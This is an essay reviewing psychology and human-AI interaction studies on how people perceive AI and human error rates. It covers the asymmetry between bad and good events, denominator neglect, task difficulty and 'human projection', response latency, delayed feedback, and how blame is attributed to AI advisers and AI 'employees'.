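Errors are also bad events, and bad events tend to affect people more than good ones. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviewed evidence of this from relationships, learning and many other areas. Bad events are sometimes more informative or noticeable, but according to the review, they still have a stronger effect when researchers control for both. In a later interview with the British Psychological Society, *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, a co-author said that no genuine exceptions had turned up since.

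This tendency applies to human errors too, so it does not favor either party by itself. But it could widen a gap created by hidden errors. Suppose an AI and a human are equally good, but more of the human's errors stay hidden, so their known error rates are 5% and 2.5%. If an observer gives each known error the weight of three successes, the rates become 13.6% and 7.1%. The gap grows from 2.5 points to 6.5, although the ratio stays close to two to one. People do not always overestimate error rates, though. In the 2015 forecasting experiments, participants who had seen the model's errors still thought it more accurate than it was.

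People may also focus on the number of failures and neglect the number of attempts, which psychologists call denominator neglect. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, offered people $1 whenever they drew a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance. The study found a similar but weaker effect when drawing a red bean cost people $1, which is closer to the case of AI errors.

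The format of a statistic can have the same effect. *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (Yamagishi, 1997) found that people judged cancer to be riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read 24.14 out of 100. *Frequency or total number*, a study of COVID-19 statistics, found that people generally perceived more risk from a total number of cases than from a proportion. But it found only "qualified support" for denominator neglect, because people responded to the size of the denominator only when the sizes were very different.

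People often focus on the number of errors and give too little weight to the number of tasks, which is called denominator neglect. This biases them against whoever does more tasks, usually the AI. Users also often don't know how many tasks the AI has done, since few count the correct answers they receive.

### Ten diagrams and a bid

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a preregistered experiment from April 2026, tested how both the number and the kind of errors affect people's reliance on AI. It was motivated by the "jagged frontier" of AI, which means that AI systems fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at some people find hard. The researchers expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones.

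Each of the 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, which ranged from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a fork. The researchers decided in advance which attempts would fail. Each of six groups saw one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Before each result, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, and earned 10 cents for a correct guess. Afterwards they saw a summary with the percentage of errors.

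Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. For each task the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the tool is worth. Someone who is indifferent to risk and expects a 60% chance of success should bid 30 cents. Participants learned how their own prompts had done only at the end, so those results could not affect their later bids.

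| Hypothesis | Result | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| More errors lower bids | 27 cents after one error, 24 after three, 21 after five | Yes |
| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard tasks | 23 cents against 25, which could be chance | No |
| Difficulty matters more after several errors than after one | Gap of 1 cent after several, 2 cents after one | No |
| Three easy-task errors are at least as bad as five hard-task errors | Within the 5-cent margin | Yes |
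| One easy-task error is at least as bad as three hard-task errors | Narrowly missed the threshold | No |

The fourth result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers treated the easy-task errors as "at least as bad" if bids after them were less than 5 cents higher. But two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the hypothesis could hold even if nobody cared about difficulty.

Participants also reacted mildly to the number of errors. Those who saw one error bid 27 cents, and those who saw five still bid 21. If they had been indifferent to risk and had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they saw, the bids would have been 45 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents instead of 6. Doubts about their own prompts could explain why the one-error group bid only 27 cents, but the same proportional discount would have put the five-error group at 15 cents.

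Difficulty did matter in two other measurements. Errors on easy tasks lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard tasks did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task errors. After the easy-task errors, they also bid about 9 cents less than participants who followed AI more closely.

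The researchers suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can learn it. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, but everyone knows what it can do. Errors in everyday use of AI are rarely orderly, but in this experiment the failures were sorted by difficulty and the diagrams appeared in order, which made the pattern easy to spot. A participant who spotted it could have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. Because the final round had as many easier tasks as harder ones, the average bid might have barely changed.

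### Assuming that AI finds the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, did find that people treat failures on easy tasks as more serious. They propose that people judge an AI much as a teacher judges a student. People picture a single level of ability, expect less success on harder tasks, and assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection and write it as

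perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

Failing an easy question is then strong evidence of low ability, because able students almost never do it, while both able and weak students fail many hard questions. Suppose you think an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. You expect a strong system to fail 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a weak system to fail 20% and 80%. If the AI fails one easy task, the chance that it is strong drops from 50% to 2 ÷ (2 + 20), or 9%. If it fails one hard task instead, the chance drops only to 40 ÷ (40 + 80), or 33%.

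This reasoning is valid if the AI struggles with the same tasks as people. To find out, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to adults and to ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version). ChatGPT got 82% right, while the average person got 67%, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people had failed that problem. The model is long out of date, but the experiment was about what people believe.

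Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and about 65% of the hardest. They gave it a 100% chance of success in 43% of their predictions, while other participants gave a random person the same chance in 14% of theirs. So people expected perfection from ChatGPT mostly on problems that looked easy to them.

The researchers then revealed one success or failure on a different problem. Expectations fell further when the failed problem was easy. Based on the published regression, an easy failure lowered expected success by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one for ChatGPT and about 11 points more for a human, although the samples are too small to establish that people treated the two differently. People therefore drew this inference about both humans and ChatGPT, but it misled them more often about ChatGPT because human success does depend on what humans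 find difficult.

These results may be compatible with the diagram experiment. A fall of 5 percentage points in expected success should lower a bid for a 50-cent reward by about 2.5 cents. The gap in the diagram experiment was 1 or 2 cents, and the researchers had planned their sample to detect a gap of about 5 cents. The conversion is rough because people saw a single outcome in one study and ten outcomes plus a summary of the error rate in the other.

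Dreyfuss and Raux got a clearer result in a field experiment, in which they showed about 900 current or expecting parents wrong answers from a real parenting chatbot. They paired answers that other parents had rated equally useless, but one in each pair was a more reasonable misunderstanding of the question. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on baby food is a much stranger reply than advice on where to install the seat. Participants who saw the stranger errors lowered their expectations by 80% more than those who saw the reasonable ones. Offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% chose the chatbot after the stranger errors and 49% after the reasonable ones. Few people in either group then used it (1.3% against 3.3%, or roughly 6 people against 15).

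Projection can also make people trust an AI too much. In another experiment, participants repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to a human or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to split the work. Yet after 60 rounds, 34% of participants who had used an AI with a name and a humanlike manner gave it every problem, compared with 15% of those whose AI was presented as a plain "black box". Success on hard problems had apparently convinced some people that the AI must be better at the easy ones too. With ten problems of each kind, people would get an average of 14.4 correct answers by splitting the work and 13.2 by giving it all to the AI.

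### Missed people beside the railway

People made some allowance for difficulty in the mathematics experiment, but less in the 2025 train-detection study, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*. Participants rated a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. They gave it about 95 out of 100 when it found everyone, but about 70 when it missed some people, even though those people were barely visible.

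That fall is not necessarily a bias, since an AI that misses someone has done a worse job, and participants were rating its work rather than estimating an error rate. The effect of danger on their ratings is harder to justify, because the instructions explained that the AI could not assess danger and only had to detect people. Yet the position of the missed person affected ratings more than anything else. When the missed person was hard to see, participants rated the AI 36.3 if that person was on the tracks close to the train, and 81.9 if the person was far away and off the tracks. That difference matters for safety, but it is a poor guide to how often the system misses people.

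How long a miss lasted had little effect on participants' ratings. They rated the AI higher when it missed someone in only two of a scene's ten images, but whether it missed the person in three images or all ten made no clear difference. They also rated whole scenes lower than the average of their ratings for the individual images. When the AI missed someone in plain view, the scene scored 53.9, while its images averaged 69.0. A few bad images seem to have outweighed the good ones. Each of the study's three experiments had only 33 participants, and none compared the AI with a human lookout, so participants might have judged a human the same way.

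Severity mattered in a larger experiment too. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people watch an AI classify 14 images for a military or social media task. Most saw it raise exactly one false alarm. Trust averaged 2.72 out of 5 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a minor one did, although the error rate was the same. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Differences between individual groups were statistically significant only in the military task. In the social media task, some people who saw an error in the first image changed their minds as the AI classified more images correctly.

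### When an easy mistake is a fair warning

Users can usually check only the tasks they could have done themselves. Someone who asks an AI for both a sum and a legal argument may see at once that the sum is wrong but be unable to check the argument. The wrong sum is then their best evidence about the argument's quality, and it would be a mistake to ignore it.

This inference would have worked well in the mathematics data. ChatGPT failed about 20% of problems at every level of difficulty, so a user who could check only the easy ones would have estimated its error rate on the hard ones correctly. A user would have overestimated that rate by assuming that an AI that fails a fifth of the easy problems must fail most of the hard ones, as a student probably would.

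When an AI fails an easy task, that is also a good reason to give that kind of task to a person. People rarely fail easy tasks, so a person would probably have avoided the error. On a hard task, the person might well have failed too. Users can decide which tasks to reassign without judging the AI's general ability, provided they keep a separate record for each kind of task.

The difficulty of a task also affects how soon people find errors in it. Almost any user can catch a wrong sum within seconds, while a flaw in a legal argument may go unnoticed until an expert reads it. If human workers make most of their errors on hard tasks, people will tend to find those errors late. If an AI also fails at easy tasks, people will see those errors immediately and treat them as especially strong evidence of low ability. The experiments in this section did not test the combined effect of easy tasks and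 immediate discovery, because they did not vary how long an error stayed hidden.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that he suspected AI models hallucinate less than humans, though "in more surprising ways", and that the comparison depends on the measure. *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (Business Today, 2025), which reported his remarks, mentions internal tests in which Claude models beat people on factual quizzes, but gives no figures. Amodei has a commercial interest in the claim, and he acknowledged that models still make errors in open-ended work. Writing clinical notes is one such task, and in the vendor's comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, the AI hallucinated more often than the physicians did.

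Even if Amodei is right on both counts, AI might not earn a better reputation than human workers. In the parenting experiment, a strange error by the chatbot lowered people's expectations 1.8 times as much as a reasonable one. At that rate, a chatbot that made only strange errors would have to make about 44% fewer errors than a human who made only reasonable ones to lose the same amount of confidence. This assumes that people react to a human's reasonable errors as they did to the chatbot's, which the experiment did not test.

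## How the speed of an answer changes judgments of its accuracy

When an AI system finishes a task quickly, people don't always find out quickly whether the result was right. A sales forecast, for example, can't be checked until the end of the quarter, whether a computer made it in two seconds or an analyst made it in two days. But if people treat the time spent on an answer as a clue to its quality, speed could change AI's reputation before anyone has found an error.

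### Slow forecasts from algorithms and colleagues

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. People judged an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate when it took longer to make them, but judged a person's slower predictions to be more accurate.

In each of the first two studies, about 300 people imagined that they were predicting either students' success at a university or a company's sales. In the scenario, they had to consult another prediction first, which came from a colleague for half of them and from an algorithm called StatCast for the other half. Each participant read descriptions of six predictions, three of which had arrived quickly ("immediately", "straight away") and three slowly ("after a long pause"). Nobody actually had to wait, and participants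 in the first study were told only how long each prediction had taken, not what it was.

The effects were small, as measured by a version of Cohen's *d* for repeated ratings. Slowness raised the perceived accuracy of human predictions by 0.25 in Study 1 and 0.15 in Study 2, and lowered that of algorithmic predictions by 0.11 and 0.14.

Study 3 repeated the sales task with 486 people. Their average accuracy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

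| Who made the prediction | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |

Speed affected judgments of the colleague's accuracy about seven times as much as judgments of the algorithm's. The effect on human predictions was also much larger than in the first two studies (0.85), perhaps because of how the researchers asked. Participants first rated how much effort the colleague had made, and the researchers then reminded them in the accuracy question that the response had been "delayed" or "quick".

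### Effort as a sign of quality

People often judge work by the effort behind it, a habit psychologists call the effort heuristic. Efendić and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which people thought a painting was better if it had supposedly taken 18 hours instead of 4. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that signs of effort, such as time spent, improve people's opinion of creative work even when AI made it. *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which people considered slow, deliberate thinkers more intelligent and reliable than intuitive ones, even when both got accurate results.

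Efendić and colleagues argue that effort only improves someone's reputation if the task seems hard for them. In Study 3, 81% of participants said that predicting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants thought the slow colleague and the slow algorithm had both put in more effort than the fast ones. The more effort they saw in the colleague's prediction, the more accurate they thought it was, but perceived effort and perceived accuracy were unrelated for the algorithm.

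That explains why slowness doesn't raise an algorithm's ratings, but not why it lowers them. The researchers suggest people may suspect a slow algorithm of having a bug.

In two smaller experiments, with 100 people each, participants were told how hard each prediction was. A prediction was easy if nine or ten useful facts were available, and very difficult if there were only one or two. People rated slow predictions as more accurate when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one experiment and about the same in the other. Even when people knew the difficulty, a slow response helped the human's ratings more than the algorithm's, so difficulty is probably only part of the explanation.

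In Study 6, 200 people rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and ask a colleague instead. Their answers averaged 3.90 out of 7 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a fast one. Another 50 people, who knew nothing about the algorithm's speed, averaged 3.54, almost the same as after a fast prediction. People seem to expect algorithms to be fast, so a slow prediction hurts their opinion of an algorithm more than a fast one helps it.

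### Losing faith before the match

In Study 5, people's opinion of a slow algorithm kept falling although they learned nothing about its error rate. The 236 participants rated predictions for 12 English football matches that were still a week away. One group read that every prediction had arrived quickly, and the other that every prediction had arrived slowly. The slow group rated the first prediction 0.44 points lower than the fast group did, and the twelfth 0.78 points lower.

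Study 7 added a small financial stake. Its 200 participants saw predictions with randomly assigned response times of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds, then picked three and earned 5 pence for each one that came true. They chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time, although the response times carried no information about accuracy. Americans, who knew less about English football, chose fast predictions more often than British participants did (67.6% versus 59.3%).

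### Waiting for a chatbot

People may interpret a pause differently when they are talking to a chatbot. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, studied 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. They randomly assigned each person to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each GPT-4o answer began. The text then appeared at the same pace for everyone.

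About half of the participants did three creation tasks, such as writing a slogan or filling in the missing part of an article. The rest did three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist. Everyone then rated the chatbot's answers on seven scales, each from 1 to 7.

People who waited longer rated the answers as more thoughtful. The average rating was 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds, while ratings at 20 seconds did not differ clearly from either. The usefulness result is less certain because seven ratings were tested, and one could look significant by chance.

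Delay had no detectable effect on whether people trusted the chatbot's information or thought it had understood the task correctly, the two ratings closest to perceived accuracy. People can find an answer thoughtful without thinking it more likely to be right.

Participants rated the answers as clearer, more relevant and more useful in the creation tasks than in the advice tasks, but the effect of delay did not differ significantly between the two types of task. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. About 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after long waits and in advice tasks.

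All participants used the same model, but they wrote their own prompts, so the answers varied. WSN, New York University's student newspaper, wrongly reported that the chatbot gave the same answers in every condition. Random assignment should balance out most of the variation in the answers, but some people who faced longer waits said they put more into each prompt to avoid asking again, and better prompts may have led to better answers.

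### The same text, shown at two speeds

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares identical texts shown at different speeds, using data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a visitor repeated an earlier visitor's question, the site randomly either generated a new answer or reused a stored one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, over a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored answers appeared in full in a median of 0.3 seconds.

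The same text won 57% of its votes, excluding ties, when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, although the site's designers had expected faster answers to seem more reliable. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to label the text incorrect when it appeared at once. They may have picked that label to justify a choice they had already made, so the label is only indirect evidence of how accurate they thought the text was.

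However, answers that appeared gradually won no more often when busy servers slowed them down. The researchers estimate that doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. Voters may have given credit for work they could see, or they may have found gradual text easier to follow.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) shows a similar pattern. Participants knew that the AI lacked an important piece of information. They agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning made people more likely to agree, and extensive reasoning made almost no further difference.

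Tan told WSN that a designer could make a model seem more powerful by slowing it down. The French data give little support for that. Both results could still be correct, because Tan's experiment delayed the first word, while in the French data busy servers slowed the whole answer.

### Why waiting helps some systems and hurts others

In a laboratory study of AI advice, *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) also found the opposite of the forecasting result. The 116 students, who were paid according to their results, showed less algorithm aversion when the AI took a long time to respond, both in tasks that called for quick intuition and in tasks that called for slow deliberation.

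The findings probably conflict because people imagine different machines doing different things. StatCast was a statistical formula, and most people expect a computer to finish a calculation at once, so they may take a delay as a sign that something has gone wrong. A pause from a chatbot can look like thought. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants who could see a chatbot's "thinking" described the time it took as effort. When the chatbot played an expert, they believed this effort improved its suggestion, and they said they trusted it more. This fits the idea that slowness helps when the task seems hard for whoever is doing it.

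But people don't always welcome a pause in conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with virtual characters that responded at different speeds. Longer delays made the characters seem less competent. Most participants (57%) preferred a character that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 61% disliked one that took 6.5 seconds. A silence of several seconds is probably more awkward in speech than in a chat window.

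The forecasting participants only read about delays, while a real delay gives people time to think. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) gave people an algorithm's advice on simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm was slower, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, they said they had often used the wait to reconsider their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's. In this study, the delay helped people judge the algorithm better instead of just raising or lowering their opinion of it.

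In a supplementary study by Efendić and colleagues, people rated slow predictions from both humans and algorithms as more accurate than fast ones, but only if the forecaster had average expertise. Perhaps people expect the task to be hard for a mediocre algorithm.

### Are slow answers more accurate?

Extra time often helps an AI system. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that more reasoning effort often raised the overall success rate, but models sometimes failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. Time is an imperfect guide to people's accuracy too, because someone who answers quickly may have had more practice. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), participants took 31.7 seconds on average to choose between their first pair of social media posts and 13.2 seconds for their fifteenth.

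A system's slow answers can be wrong more often than its fast ones, even when extra time makes it more accurate, if it only slows down for hard questions. Suppose an AI answers easy questions in 2 seconds and gets 2% of them wrong. It spends 20 seconds on each hard question and gets 20% wrong, but it would get 40% wrong if it answered them in 2 seconds. Its slow answers are ten times as likely to be wrong as its fast ones, so a user would be right to trust them less. The user would also be right to want the AI to take its time, because this halves its errors on hard questions.

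### A fast AI against a slow human

At work, people usually compare a fast AI with a slower person. In Study 3 by Efendić and colleagues, the fast algorithm scored 4.91 for perceived accuracy and the slow colleague 4.85, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When both were fast, the algorithm led by 1.57 points, so answering slowly almost closed the gap for the colleague. Answering fast rather than slowly raised the algorithm's score by only 0.22 points.

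The leading questions in Study 3 may have exaggerated how much answering slowly helps a human. In Study 2, which did not use them, slowness helped the colleague about as much as it hurt the algorithm. The fast algorithm's lead over the slow colleague must therefore have been about the same as the algorithm's overall lead.

Speed alone therefore does not seem to make a forecasting algorithm look less accurate than a slower human, but it can lower the algorithm's perceived accuracy relative to the human's, compared with when both are equally fast. For chatbots, a quick answer may look less thoughtful, and an instant block of text may look worse in general, but the chatbot experiments did not compare either with a slow human expert.

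Participants in the forecasting and chatbot experiments also never learned the true error rates of the systems they rated. We therefore cannot tell whether speed made their beliefs more or less accurate, or convert a difference on a 7-point scale into a difference in estimated errors. In the football study, the Americans relied on speed more than the British, who knew the teams better, which suggests that speed matters most when people have little else to judge by. It should therefore have the most influence where people discover mistakes late or never.

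## What people learn when mistakes surface late

A bookkeeper's error can't lower anyone's opinion of the bookkeeper until someone finds it. Even then, people may hold an error found late against the worker less than one found right away, because they may have forgotten who did the work or may blame something more recent. Psychologists have mostly studied this question with key presses, medicines and games rather than employees.

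### A key and a triangle

In an experiment by Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson (1989), participants pressed a key and judged how strongly this caused a triangle to light up on a computer screen. Pressing the key raised the chance of a flash by 75 percentage points, but the flash came between 0 and 16 seconds later. With longer delays, participants thought the key had less effect. Later papers disagree about how long the delay must be before judgments suffer. *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality* (Buehner and May, 2003) says that people fail to identify the cause after more than two seconds, while *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours* (Zhang and Rottman, 2023) says that ratings fell after more than four.

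Shanks and his colleagues thought that each pairing of a press and a flash strengthens a mental association, but less so when the gap is longer. Buehner and May replied that the effect of a delay depends on how long people expect to wait. In a 2006 experiment that Zhang and Rottman describe, participants who expected a long delay rated a slow cause higher than a fast one.

How long people expect an effect to take can change how many failures they count. Suppose 15 of 20 key presses produce a flash, always five seconds later. An observer who waits two seconds after each press will count 20 failures, plus 15 flashes that seem unrelated to the presses. An observer who waits six seconds will correctly count 15 successes and 5 failures.

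A manager has to match errors to workers in the same way. An auditor expects bookkeeping errors to surface months later and can check the records to see who made the entry. A manager without those records may blame whoever is doing the job when the error appears. If an AI system has just replaced the bookkeeper, the manager could blame the AI for the bookkeeper's old mistakes, so late discovery would hurt the AI's reputation instead of protecting it.

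### Medicine one day, pain the next

Zhang and Rottman tested delays of hours, because delays of a few seconds are a poor model of an error that surfaces a month later. Their study ran on participants' phones for 16 days. They analyzed data from 200 people, who imagined that they had arthritis and were taking a drug for a different condition. Each day, the phone showed whether they had taken the drug. Then, either immediately or about 3, 9 or 21 hours later, it showed whether they were in pain.

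For some participants, the drug seemed to cause pain, which occurred on six of the eight days with the drug and two of the eight days without it. For the others, these figures were reversed. Before learning each outcome, participants predicted whether they would be in pain, without being reminded whether they had taken the drug.

In the second half of the study, longer delays made these predictions worse. Compared with no delay, a 21-hour delay reduced the difference between participants' predictions for days with and without the drug by an estimated 23 percentage points. The researchers interpret this as slower learning, but some participants may have forgotten whether they had taken the drug that day.

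By the end, participants in all four groups had learned what the drug did about equally well. Delay had no significant effect on how strong they thought the drug's effect was, on their forecasts of future pain or on whether they would keep taking it. It may have had a lasting effect on their estimates of how many days had fallen into each combination of drug and pain. Estimates from people with longer delays implied a somewhat weaker link, but the evidence was borderline. Of the four measures, this one is the closest to estimating an error rate, which also depends on remembering how often something happened.

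Participants had little memory of individual days. When asked which of two pairs of pictures had appeared together on the same trial, they chose correctly 51% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They had still learned the general pattern. A manager may likewise form a fair impression of a colleague without remembering particular mistakes.

Participants also learned more easily that the drug relieved pain than that it caused it, probably because people expect medicine to help. Delay didn't increase this difference. If the same holds for workers, people who expect a colleague to be reliable may be slow to accept evidence of mistakes, but no slower when the evidence arrives late.

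This is the best evidence against the idea that people discount late outcomes just because they are late. But the study made late outcomes unusually easy to learn from, because there was only one possible cause, every outcome arrived, and participants knew when to expect it. Even in the 21-hour group, each outcome appeared before the next dose, so nobody could match it to the wrong dose.

Work is rarely so orderly. If a person does ten tasks a day and their errors typically take 30 days to surface, they will have done about 300 other tasks in the meantime. Zhang and Rottman warn that other events during a delay could make its effect worse. They also cite experiments, with delays of seconds, in which people judged a cause to be weaker when its delay varied more, even if the average delay was the same. Delays vary in human work too, where an error can surface the next morning or three years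 later.

The length of the delay may also matter less than its ratio to the time between outcomes. One theory of animal learning, which the paper cites, predicts that a longer delay does not hinder learning if the outcomes are spaced out in proportion. If this is also true of people, a manager could learn more easily from one serious error a year than from a small error every day, when each error surfaces after a month.

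### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. A kind environment gives people plenty of accurate feedback that links each outcome to the right action or judgment, while in a wicked one the feedback is poor, misleading or missing (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015, *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*).

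A New York doctor in the early 20th century was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt his patients' tongues, predicted typhoid and was always right, because his hands were spreading the disease. He got plenty of feedback, but it wrongly taught him that he was good at diagnosis.

Under the 2015 definition, a learning environment is kind when the cases people learn from resemble the cases they later have to judge, and wicked when they don't. The definition does not mention speed, although people often describe kind environments as ones with fast feedback. A manager who eventually hears about every error, and who made it, is in a fairly kind environment even if the news takes a year. A chatbot user is in a wicked environment if they see the obvious errors instantly but never see the subtle ones.

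The paper's main example is a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and so never learns how the others would have performed. Someone judging a colleague by the errors that have surfaced is also missing data, and Hogarth and colleagues say it is unclear, even in principle, how to correct for this.

Two other problems in the paper affect the comparison between AI and human workers. One is the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever went badly and so never find out if they were wrong about it. Suppose a manager tries an AI and a human on ten tasks each, and drops either one if an error comes to light that day. Both err on 5% of tasks. If the AI's errors are visible at once, the manager has a 40% chance of dropping it. If the human's errors take a median of 30 days to surface, the chance of dropping the human is below 1%. A manager who keeps the human will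 correct their opinion of the human later, as the errors surface, but a dropped AI gets no chance to improve its record.

Few managers are that strict, and trying an AI again is usually easy. But the insulin data can't rule out a hot stove effect, because patients who gave up on the algorithm early may be missing from the data.

A belief can also produce its own evidence, as the doctor's did. Managers who expect AI to make more mistakes may check its work more closely and therefore find more of them. The AI's known error rate would then be higher than a human's even if their true error rates were equal.

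### Two AI advisers in a naval game

When several workers contribute to one result, a late outcome may not reveal which of them made the mistake. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. They analyzed data from 26 people, who each played six games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, players decided how many of their five aircraft would defend their own carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended a number for defense and another a number for attack.

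The final score depended on the whole series of decisions. Players could see a running score, but it did not show which decisions had helped or hurt.

Neither adviser was reliably right. The defense adviser favored sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, but the best scores came from sending them later and a few at a time. The timing of the attack affected scores less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early, as the attack adviser recommended, often attacked later in the next game without changing their defense. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser.

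The researchers inferred this blame from players' tactics. They asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had given bad advice, but did not analyze the answers. A player who waits longer to attack after a loss may blame the attack adviser, or may want to keep some aircraft in reserve.

The statistics may not support the conclusion either. The published coefficients and standard errors imply that the main test of attack timing used 27 pairs of consecutive games. In 15 pairs, the player attacked early in the first game, and 11 of those first games went badly. In the other 12, the player attacked late in the first game, and only 2 of those games went badly. These counts reproduce the published test result (χ² = 9.18), and they appear to include both players who kept their timing and players who changed it. If so, the test shows that bad games were more common when players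 attacked early, not that players changed their timing more often after a bad game. Attacking later would then have been a reasonable response to losing, although early attacks may not have caused the losses, because some games were harder than others.

Even with stronger statistical evidence, the experiment couldn't show that delay caused players to blame the wrong adviser, because no group got immediate feedback on each decision. It also had no human adviser, so it couldn't test whether people excuse humans more readily than AI. It is better read as an example of how hard it is to learn from one score when several advisers contributed to it.

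Parakh and Feigh cite a 2025 study by Brailsford and colleagues in which people were more likely to split credit for good outcomes between the human and the AI, but to blame bad outcomes on only one of them. They did not consistently blame one more than the other.

### The same errors under three labels

A larger experiment, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), did include a human worker. Researchers from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. Managers in the same field all got the same documents, but the researchers randomly told them that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The true error rate was identical for all three, so any difference in the known error rate would have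 come from the managers.

On average, managers found errors almost equally well whether the work was labeled as an AI tool's or a human's. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors found with the share of flagged passages that were errors. Managers averaged 0.48 with the AI tool label, and the estimated difference for the human label was 0.001. This is evidence against the idea that managers find more errors in AI work because they check it harder, at least when they have to review it right away. In ordinary work, they might check a colleague's draft less often, or not at all.

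Managers also divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organization's leadership and the AI system. With the AI tool label, they assigned 59% to themselves and 14% to the AI. With the human label, their own share was only about 3 percentage points lower, while the AI's was about 14 points lower and the team's was 12 points higher.

The widely reported results come from a subgroup, the 23% of managers who said in the registration survey that their organization listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. In this subgroup, the review score was 0.44 with the AI tool label and about 0.07 lower with the AI employee label. With the employee label, managers also took about 9 points less of the responsibility, gave about 8 points more to the AI, and were 22 points more likely to ask for another review, even though an unnecessary request cost them money.

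Scores in this subgroup were higher with the human label than with the AI employee label. These managers would therefore have reported a lower known error rate for the AI employee than for an equally good human, the opposite of what people usually suspect. But the AI's better reputation would have come from managers missing more of its errors, and its users would have borne the consequences.

If 23% of the 813 managers worked at such organizations, only about 60 of them saw each label. These organizations also chose to list AI agents, so they may differ from others in ways that affected the results. However, the researchers found no similar pattern when they compared managers by company size, industry or use of AI.

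BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) says that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but omits that this result applied only to a subgroup. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also leaves out the subgroup. In the draft paper, no main outcome showed a significant average effect.

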